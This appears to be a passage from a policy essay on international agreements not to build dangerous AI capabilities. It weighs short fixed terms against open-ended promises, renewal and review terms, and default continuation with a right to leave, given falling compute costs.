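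One response is to make the promise for a shorter term. The state in the earlier example keeps a thousandth of the compute it needs for the capability, and that need falls 10× a year. After two years it still has only a tenth of what it needs, so the shortage of compute helps hold it to a two-year promise for the whole term. Under a five-year promise, it has enough compute after three years, and for the last two only inspection and the fear of consequences hold it back.

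Renewing the two-year term on the same conditions would give only one more year of protection, because the state would then have enough compute to build the capability. To restore the original thousandfold gap at the start of the second term, the parties would have to cut the permitted compute to a hundredth of its first-term level. A government might well refuse that cut even if it would have accepted the first agreement.

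A known end date also invites the sudden jump in capability that critics of a pause fear, because states could stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day after the agreement expires. A short agreement makes most sense if governments have something specific to finish before it ends, such as repairing essential computer systems or building vaccine factories.

Regular reviews would let the parties keep the promise only where they still needed it. Negotiators already have to revise compute thresholds, and they could also reassess how much each forbidden use is worth. If tests showed that hospitals and power companies could withstand attacks by models at the old level, the agreement could permit those models. If a country outside the agreement had built far more capable ones, the parties would be giving up a competitive position without preventing the capability from being built. They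 would have to bring that country in or reconsider the promise.

The parties would also have to decide what happens if they can't agree at a review. If the agreement lapses unless everyone renews it, any one state can end it by doing nothing. If it continues unless everyone agrees to end it, a state may be stuck with a restriction that no longer protects anyone. For a capability with no good defence, it seems better for the agreement to continue by default, with a formal right to leave after notice, because a state that wants its freedom back must then declare that it is leaving.

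AI that its developers can't control may be unsafe to build even with a better defence or a lead over rivals. Falling costs would still let more states build it. A fixed-term promise not to build it would be appropriate only if researchers could reasonably expect to solve the control problem before the term ended.
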